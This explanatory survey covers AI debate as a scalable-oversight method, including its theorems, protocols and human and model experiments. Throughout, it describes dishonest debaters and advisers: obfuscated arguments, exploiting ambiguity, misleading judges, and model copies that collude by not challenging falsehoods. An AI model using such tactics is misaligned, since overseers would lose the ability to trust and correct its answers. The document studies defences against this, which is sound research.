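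But "optimal play" is a very strong assumption. The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best possible statement and have unlimited computing power to find it. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 10¹⁰⁰. The debaters can halve the disputed range about 333 times, so the judge only has to do some addition and test one number. But the honest debater needs to know the count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps, far beyond any computer.

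Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) question the comparison itself in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They think an AI system's advantage over people will probably come less from raw computation than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. If they are right, the size of PSPACE is a poor guide to what debate could do in practice. The halving argument would still be useful, since it saves the judge almost as much work on a thousand easy steps as on a thousand hard ones.

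### A judge who sees six pixels

The 2018 paper also included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues had trained it on random selections of pixels from the digit itself, leaving out the blank background. The two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal. They could not falsify the pixels. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely.

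| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest debater wins, liar free to change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest debater wins, liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance made a large difference. The honest debater then had only one specific false claim to refute. Without that requirement, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed.

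The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule against revealing blank pixels. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, and the honest debater was not allowed to show it. So even when the debaters have opposed interests and can show only truthful evidence, a liar can win if the rules exclude the evidence that would refute the lie.

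The experiment is weak evidence about debate between trained systems. The debaters were not trained. A search program chose their moves by trying thousands of continuations on the actual judge, which is closer to optimal play than a trained model would probably get. Irving and colleagues also decided in advance which debater would be honest. They compared debate with random pixels, so the experiment did not test whether two opponents are better than one adviser who picks all the pixels. The debaters also made no arguments or sub-claims beyond naming a digit.

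### Steps that only a person can judge

The comparison with NP exaggerates the advantage of having two debaters, because it assumes that a single prover hands over a proof and answers no questions. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE if the judge can ask it random questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this result does not remove the need for a second debater. Shamir's method requires a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has such a description for a step like "decide whether this study has a serious flaw".

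Theorists represent steps of this kind with a human-judgement oracle, an imaginary device that answers a simple question as a human would. The debaters and the judge can put questions to it but cannot see how it works. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a debater consults the oracle by predicting from its training what a person would say, while the judge's questions go to a real person. The aim is to keep the judge's questions few, since only those take up human time. The 2018 debate theorem still holds when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle, but Shamir's result does not.

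An exception is what Chen and colleagues call a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a conclusion would change only if more than 1% of the human judgements behind it were wrong. A single prover who reports a false conclusion must then have misreported more than 1% of them, and a judge who checks 500 at random has a less than 1% chance of missing every misreported one. The prover has to commit to its answers before it knows which ones the judge will check. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, get a similar effect by restoring the AI model to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adapt its answer to the other questions. In their test, the oracle was a digit classifier like the 2018 judge. The judge typically consulted this classifier about 76 times, while running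 the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations.

If a conclusion depends on every one of a million judgements being right, random checks are useless, and a critic who can point to the wrong judgement is valuable. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. This is somewhat unfair, because debate is meant to make truthfulness the winning strategy rather than to assume it. Still, if two copies of a model both prefer not to challenge a falsehood, the debate theorems do not protect the judge, whereas random checks on a robust computation would still work.

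### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed doubly-efficient debate so that the honest debater would not need unlimited computing power. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with a reasonable amount of computation. In the basic version, both debaters get the same instructions, which can be in ordinary language, and argue about the result of following them.

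In one form of the game, the proposer writes a complete transcript of its work. The critic names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the few earlier entries it depends on. If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than doing the task once. The judge consults the human-judgement oracle a fixed number of times, however large *T* is.

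An honest debater can win without searching through all the lies its opponent might tell. An honest proposer does the task and records each step in a transcript. An honest critic does the same task and looks for the first line where the proposer's transcript differs from its own. A liar with unlimited computing power could write a more ingenious transcript, but any transcript that starts correctly and ends in a false conclusion must contain a wrong step, and the critic will find it. Within this model, the 2018 paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is a theorem.

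Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Asking experts to read every contract a model drafts in training would be far too expensive. With doubly-efficient debate, the experts would read only the passage the critic disputes.

People also disagree with each other, and with themselves on different days, so the paper has a version for noisy answers. Suppose one model, the proposer, is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its methods are clearly flawed. The proposer has to state how likely a person would be to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the critic objects, human raters judge whether the study has the flaw, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

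A dishonest proposer can also exploit steps that could reasonably go either way. By choosing the outcome it likes at every such step, it could reach a conclusion that was very unlikely overall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having the two debaters generate each outcome together. Each debater independently names a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If a step should come out "yes" 75% of the time, the answer is "yes" when the result is at most 0.75. As long as one debater chooses at random, the other cannot change the odds.

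The number of human answers needed in the noisy version depends on how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. If the effect can build up over the whole task, debate may not reduce the number at all. Even when the number doesn't grow with the task, it can be large. With the proof's constants, and a final probability that shifts no more than the answers do, the judge would collect about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A tighter proof could probably reduce this a great deal, but the theorem is better evidence that the number need not grow with the task than that anyone could collect enough answers today.

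A more basic limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that it applies only to work that a person could in principle have verified by reading the whole transcript. If the model devises its own plan, the person must also have been able to verify the plan and its justification, given enough time. So debate can replace months of human checking with a short check, but it cannot verify a conclusion if the model cannot write down its reasoning in steps people can assess. The 2018 game can handle arguments with exponentially many steps, but with realistic computing power it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Later protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), are meant to address this problem.

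### How much the judge has to read

A judge who checks only one step still has to find that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes this work in its measure of a problem's debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest side plays well.

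Their main method again has the proposer write out everything. It treats the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic gives the address of a gate whose output is wrong. With 1,024 gates, an address takes 10 bits. The judge reads the address, the disputed output and the gate's two inputs, which makes 13 bits. In general, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates, so about a million gates require 23 bits and about a billion require 33.

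The judge cannot do much better than this. The value of each bit determines which of two places the judge reads next, so a judge who reads ten bits can reach at most 1,023 places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach any of them, which takes about 20 readings. Letting the judge read at random and make mistakes up to a third of the time would reduce this by no more than about three readings.

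The main theorem is that debates with a number of readings proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with some extra help for the computer that can depend on the question's length but not its content. The 2026 paper gives a figure of around 20 readings for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. That is a little too optimistic, because the constant of proportionality depends on the problem. For example, if the judge's checking procedure needed a circuit of *n*³ gates, the method would take about 63 readings, which is still very few.

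These figures do not convert directly into working hours, because three bits from the middle of a circuit mean nothing to a person, and the smallest unit of a real argument is more like a paragraph. The theorem also allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and the proposer has to write out every gate even though the judge reads almost none of them. The open problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include debaters with limited computing power, consultations with human judgement, and judges that are themselves opaque language models.

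### Correct answers and best play

All these theorems take the oracle's answers as the standard of truth. The 2023 paper allows for people who are inconsistent, but it leaves open whether debate can tolerate simple questions that people reliably get wrong. In a later online comment, Irving described debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation than following every branch. On this view, one has to ask first whether that computation would be safe even if slightly disturbed, and then whether training for debate produces something close to it. He notes that systematic human bias can cause failure at the first step, before training matters.

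The theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, and in the doubly-efficient case that it can carry out the strategy with a feasible amount of computation, but they do not show that a model will learn it. Lechner and colleagues study this learning problem by assuming that the debaters do not know how the judge decides and must learn it one verdict at a time. They found cases in which debaters who try to defeat each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. One plausible reason is that a debater trying only to win has no reason to steer the debate towards a verdict that would teach both sides something.

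Lechner and colleagues also found that learning from debate can be sensitive to the judge's errors, even when the debaters cooperate. In ordinary learning of this type, a learner who sees some wrong labels can eventually reduce its error rate to about the rate of wrong labels. On some problems, each wrong verdict in a debate can cause as many mistakes, up to a constant factor, as the learner would have made in total with a perfect judge.

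## Arguments that are easier to make than to refute

The halving game for the bank account works because the critic can calculate the correct balance at every halfway point. Suppose it only knows that the closing balance is wrong, perhaps from a bank statement, and can't add up hundreds of transactions. When the proposer states a balance after transaction 512, the critic can't tell which half contains the mistake, so it has to guess. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, which is no better than picking one transaction at random.

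A debater who makes an obfuscated argument puts the critic in this position on purpose. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming unlimited computing power, which would always let the critic work out the balance. Irving and others pointed out early on that debate might fail when the best play is too hard to compute, but it was unclear how often this would happen in ordinary arguments.

### Physics debates between people

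Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that debaters often made arguments that were easier to make than to refute. In their experiments, people played both the debaters and the judge, and they debated physics problems, for example about icebergs or a ball on a string. To find careful judges who would still find the problems hard, Barnes and Christiano chose people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each debater split their answer into smaller questions and answers, and the debate continued with one of those.

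Barnes and Christiano found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. One tactic was to say something ambiguous early on and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. They responded with cross-examination. The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, as it was when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it cannot tailor its answers. The debater must either commit to the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. (People cannot be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.)

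Cross-examination did not stop obfuscated arguments, because they don't depend on ambiguity. The dishonest debater can commit to every detail and answer every question consistently. One of the details is false, but neither debater knows which. Cross-examination makes the argument precise, but this helps only if the opponent can find the false detail.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests can show that such a number has smaller factors without finding any of them. The honest debater uses one of these tests. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no smaller factors because it has none below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that neither debater has any idea where the error is. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But if it could reliably say which, it could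 repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until it had factored the number.

Each debater can claim that the other's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but that it can't say where. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so the judge would have to check a huge number of steps to notice the difference.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find one is stronger evidence. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart, and they had a general recipe for making such arguments. To defend a false answer F, a debater picks a related claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. In formal logic, exactly one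 of these two claims must be false, because if A is true, it doesn't imply F. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

Honest arguments looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees, each with about 30 claims and less than half filled in. By then the debaters hardly disagreed about any single claim. Their largest difference was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. This is partly because experts often know things from experience. An expert may feel that one approach to a physics problem will get messy, but be unable to prove this to a layperson in steps. The version a layperson can follow is much longer and is structured differently from the expert's own thinking,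 so the expert may not be able to say which part of it is wrong.

This evidence comes from a small set of physics questions, and Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The benefit of obfuscation was also less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because the dishonest debater had easier ways to cause confusion. Still, the result greatly lowered their expectations for debate. In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a class of problems at least as large as PSPACE. With realistic debaters, they concluded that debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can use random numbers. An argument has to be small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

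Doubly-efficient debate takes the first option by making the proposer write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may not be enough, because the version of a computation that people can judge may be far longer than the version the AI system uses. If its length is the cube of the shorter version's, for example, 10,000 steps become a trillion, and no system could write them all out. The more recent protocols therefore rely on robust arguments.

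### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the critic's job easier by having it give reasonable odds on where the flaw might be instead of finding the flaw.

One debater, the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely the various combinations are. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The prover splits that subclaim next. At the last level, a person judges a simple claim directly. The prover gains if the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

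Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the estimator's later probabilities take its place. Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, then gives the supporting subclaims probabilities that imply 70% for the claim. If the prover said 20% was too low, it earns a reward proportional to the difference.

The factoring example shows why this helps. Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors, and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges that seem equally likely to contain the smallest one. The estimator has run a fast test, so it gives the main claim a probability of zero. It gives each range a 99% chance of being empty, and adds that exactly one range contains the smallest factor. These estimates are consistent. The prover can expect to gain points only by naming a range for which 99% is wrong, and it doesn't know where the factor is either.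 If it picks a range at random and says "too low", it gains 1 point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so its average gain is zero.

But a dishonest estimator can give the same figures about an honest argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, and the prover knows they are all true. The estimator says that the conclusion is certainly false, that each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true, and that exactly one is false. The prover can pick any subclaim and correctly say "too low", but it gains only 1 point, although the estimate for the conclusion was completely wrong.

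The theorem therefore promises success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Stability depends on a number, ρ, which measures the argument's sensitivity. If each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then however the errors are combined, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε. A conclusion that needs all of its 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly wrong. (The first preprint, in 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The revision of July 2026 corrected this.)

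The rules could allow for a ρ of 100 by making later rewards much larger than earlier ones, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward would then be a tiny fraction of the largest reward. After five rounds of splitting, that fraction is 1/ρ⁶, which is about 1 in 4,000 if ρ is 4 and 1 in a trillion if ρ is 100. Such a small difference would be very hard to detect in training.

A prover that has only unstable arguments loses even when it is right, so a developer would reject some true answers, but obfuscated arguments would not lead it to accept false ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step can ruin them. The paper suggests that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and keep debate for claims that rest on a large amount of uncertain evidence.

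The protection against false answers is also limited. The theorem guarantees that for any prover, some estimator with not much more computing power keeps the prover from profiting by lying. But the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover would have to split those 100 ranges across several rounds. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no usable way to find it, because the construction uses the correct answers at every step. The guarantee is also an average over many questions.

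Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied below the post. She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

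Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters usually have a stable honest argument available. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments could plausibly have made more use of independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where to look for a flaw.

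Irving agreed with her. He thought most experiments since the 2018 paper had been too weak to detect the problem, and wanted more debates with people and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. He also acknowledged that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, because a stronger or very different prover could choose arguments the estimator can't handle. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked Barnes why the result was not a significant update for people who had not realised that obfuscation only has to block true answers. The result does seem like progress for a company worried about sabotage, but the company would probably soon stop using a method that rejects most useful answers.

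### Checking a few papers at random

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol in 2026. It handles the same class of stable arguments, but the critic doesn't have to estimate any probabilities.

One example is a claim that everyone agrees to accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the proposer says that 66 of them meet that standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who has no idea which papers are bad can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding one the proposer is wrong about.

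Suppose the proposer says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single bad paper would overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. To be certain of finding it, the critic would have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, the critic can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the proposer loses immediately.

Li and colleagues define sensitivity for any agreed rule, not only majority voting. The critic gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. In the first case, it takes at least 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. In the second case, one error is enough,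 so each of the 50 papers gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. The critic then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the proposer's errors have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. This measure of sensitivity, known as fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the ρ in prover-estimator debate.

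The judge probably can't assess a whole paper at a glance either. So the proposer splits the claim that the paper is correct into further subclaims, and the critic picks one of those. If this happens five times, with a sensitivity of 4 each time, the chance of ending at a false statement is at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Finding a false statement should then take about 1,024 debates, each with one check by the judge. Checking everything would take 99⁵ checks, or about 9.5 billion. With a sensitivity of 50, random checking would take more than 300 million.

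Since 1,024 is an average, the judge would need about 4,700 debates for a 99% chance of catching a false claim. Running that many may be practical, but the theorem depends heavily on a perfect judge. If the judge always answers correctly, an honest proposer never loses a debate, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim. But if the judge makes a random mistake once in a thousand checks, an honest proposer will almost certainly lose at least one debate in 4,700. Comparing how often proposers lose would not help much, because a dishonest proposer might also lose only about one debate in a thousand.

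Within the model, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. A proposer with a true claim and a suitable argument wins every debate by answering correctly. If the claim is false, a critic that picks at random with the right weights will almost certainly expose it, given enough debates. The guarantee holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's best strategy depends on how its particular opponent behaves, so Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train.

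They also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and there are *d* levels, a checker who wants to be right 90% of the time has to consult human judgement at least 0.8 × ρ*ᵈ* times, or about 820 times in the example. The bound applies even if the checker can see the whole argument and an honest critic is helping. The count includes the times the critic works out for itself what a person would say, so the bound applies to the debaters' work as well as the judge's. The idea behind the proof is that an error can always be hidden where the checker is unlikely to look.

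The lower bound assumes that the statements at the bottom are all different and that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to find out what a person would say about a statement is to ask about that statement. Real judgement is less opaque. Someone who learns that a laboratory faked the data in one paper will probably distrust its other papers. A critic who knows about such connections might find a flaw much faster than the bound allows. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, but they do not know how to do it.

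### Evidence that fails together

Counting papers is a good way to settle a question only if the papers are not all wrong for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but they asked whether a human judge could tell that the pieces are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed online post, works out what happens if the evidence is not independent.

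Suppose that each of 99 papers has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is almost no chance that most of the papers are wrong. If all the papers use the same dataset, and there is a 5% chance that the dataset is faulty, there is a 5% chance that they are all wrong, and more papers using that dataset will not help. A judge who examines one paper at a time will see a 5% error rate in both cases. Even if the correlation between any two errors is only 0.01, no number of papers is worth more than 100 independent ones.

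This statistical argument is standard, and the post applies it to a construction in the 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper. It does not undermine Li and colleagues' random checks in the same way. If a shared dataset is faulty, and the judge can see this by looking at any of the papers that use it, the first check may well expose the fault. But the fault does weaken the rule that everyone agreed on at the start, because a majority of papers is no longer good evidence for the claim. The protocol may even encourage reliance on shared data, because a proposer that loses whenever its argument looks sensitive has a reason to pad the argument, for example with 66 papers that reanalyse a single survey. The sensitivity test would not detect this padding, because it only counts how many subclaims would have to be wrong.

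### An attempt to train the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for the AAAI Summer Symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) describe an attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator were small open models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of up to several thousand words. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to train the prover to earn more reward.

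The models learned very little. The smallest estimator was right about 60% of the time, with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed around or below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator put every probability near one half, even though it could read the passage.

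Guan and Hou list four of the theory's assumptions that did not hold. The estimates were inaccurate, the subclaims drifted from their parent claims, the prover did not adapt to the estimator, and the rewards had little to do with correctness. These failures probably made each other worse, since incoherent subclaims are harder to judge, and erratic verdicts give the estimator less to learn from.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training changes a model, and say that it is not just a matter of scale. This seems too strong. We learn little about where the incentives lead from a prover that hardly changes, and a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts may simply be unable to play the game. They themselves list model size as a limitation and say that the result does not refute the protocol. Their debates were shallow and contained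 no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. The result does suggest that setting up the rewards correctly is not enough to make small models behave as the theorem requires.

### Whether a rival is needed

The critic in Li and colleagues' protocol never has to decide whether a subclaim is true. Its honest strategy is a fixed procedure for picking subclaims at random. When each claim has only a few subclaims, the judge could probably use an ordinary, non-competing computer program instead. The proposer stays honest because it can't predict which statement the judge will inspect, much as the chance of a tax audit keeps taxpayers honest without a competitor.

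The single-prover protocols that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 have no critic. The computation has to be robust to a small fraction of wrong answers, as in the example of checking 500 human judgements at random. In the most efficient version, the prover first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole record of questions and answers, so that it can't change the record later. It then proves that the conclusion follows from the record and reveals a few random entries for the judge to check.

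Li and colleagues note that, for a single step of an argument, this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. If the result can change only when more than 1% of the answers are wrong, ρ is at most about 100. But Chen and colleagues' method requires a full description of the computation in advance, whereas a debater can come up with subclaims as it goes. This seriously restricts the method's use on something like a research paper, because nobody can write down beforehand every question a good reviewer would ask.

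Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. For example, one could rephrase a question, or ask several people and take the majority answer. Correlated evidence is again a problem, because several people who share a misconception may be no more reliable than one.

Another protocol handles computations that are not robust, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points, so if the prover's answers follow the wrong polynomial, checking one random point out of a million will expose it at least 99.999% of the time. A database can be converted into this form, but it is hard to see how human judgement could be, because the judge would need a person's answers at points between the real questions, where there is nothing meaningful to ask.

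Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults an oracle. A rival is more useful when it can point out something that random checks would take a long time to find, as the critic in doubly-efficient debate can. The critic may recognise a bad lemma from experience, even if the argument is too long to write out. It may also object to counting 66 papers separately because they share one survey, even if the proposer has described each one correctly.

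Neither rival debaters nor random checks help the judge if an argument is very long, depends on every step, and has a flaw that neither side can locate. The judge can then avoid mistakes only by rejecting all arguments of this kind, including the sound ones. How harmful this would be depends on how often difficult questions have stable arguments for their true answers, which Brown-Cohen and Irving left open in 2025. Pfau suggested testing this by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

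## Whether judges decide better after hearing both sides

The protocols for long arguments all end with a judge who looks at one small claim and gets it right. Experimenters have mostly studied a simpler format called free-form debate, in which two AI models exchange a few short speeches about a question, without having to split their claims into subclaims, and a judge then decides who is right. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. In most experiments on free-form debate, the researchers told existing models to argue but did not train them to win. The results are therefore much better evidence about whether judges recognise a sound objection than about how they would cope with debaters trained to persuade them.

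### How the experiments work

Debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, so experimenters have to create that gap. One method is to let the debaters read a long passage while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters quote. Often a program confirms that the quotations are genuine, which makes them verifiable evidence, like the surveyor's report in the homeowner's dispute.

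Experimenters can also show everyone the same problem and choose a judge who is worse at solving it, such as a weaker large language model (LLM) or a person without expertise. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue for including such gaps in ability because they expect future AI systems to outdo people in reasoning and knowledge, not only in access to documents.

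How well debate appears to work also depends on what experimenters compare it with. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge believes whatever a lone adviser says. With the model as adviser, the judge will be right 80% of the time if the model argues for its own answers, but 50% of the time if the experimenter makes it defend the wrong answer in half the cases. A debate that left the judge right 70% of the time would be worse than the first setup and better than the second. Letting the model choose its answer is closer to how people use AI systems today, while assigning the answer is a reasonable stand-in for an adviser who may be trying to mislead.

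A third comparison is with a judge who gets no help, since a judge may do well after a debate without having learned anything from it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol seemed to help people, and drew attention to the strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer.

### Early results

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues published two in 2022, with people as debaters. Michael and colleagues published *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* in 2023, and Khan and colleagues published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* in 2024. Kenton and colleagues then extended the work to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic.

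| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | What the judge could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | People | Only part of the text | One or two turns of debate did not significantly improve accuracy |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023 | People or GPT-4 | People | Quotations | Debate beat consultancy with skilled human debaters, but did not help with GPT-4 |
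| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | AI models | People and AI models | Quotations | Debate beat consultancy, and people reached up to 88% accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI models | AI models | Quotations on some tasks, everything on others | Debate beat consultancy on every task, but clearly beat the unaided judge only when there was a hidden text |

Debate did well when the judge could not see the text, partly because a lone adviser can conceal the passage that matters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in the 2023 consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with the same text can quote that evidence. But the judge could get the same benefit by reading the text, and in the 2024 experiments, debate did no better than a judge who had read it.

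Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When the model argued alone, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge did slightly worse if the model's answer was right, but much better if it was wrong. Whether adding an opponent is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm its mistakes would do.

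### People who already have opinions

The judges in the 2023 experiment had no strong opinions about the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on COVID-19, a subject on which people do. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They had to decide whether particular claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking aerosols. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the lone adviser, with reference sources to cite, and the judges could question them over three rounds. The adviser defended the truth about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from 448 debates and 448 sessions with the lone adviser.

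| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics started with similar accuracy, and both gained about seven percentage points from debate. Hearing from a lone adviser (consultancy) made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). But the sceptics' figure is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the groups, so debate may help both about equally.

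Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by making them less likely to abandon correct answers. They went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate also made all judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. A judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, so judges' confidence after hearing one adviser was less accurate than a constant 50%.

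Rahman and colleagues also break the consultancy results down by whether the adviser was right. Their figures imply that judges were correct in 84% of sessions with a truthful adviser and 37% of sessions with a false one. If these rates stayed the same, judges with a lone adviser would outperform the 70% accuracy of debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-4o might well be right that often if it could choose its own side, so an ordinary honest assistant could help judges more than a debate. But the 37% matters more if the concern is deception. Of the judges who heard a false adviser, 61% had started with the right answer, so the adviser talked many of them out of it.

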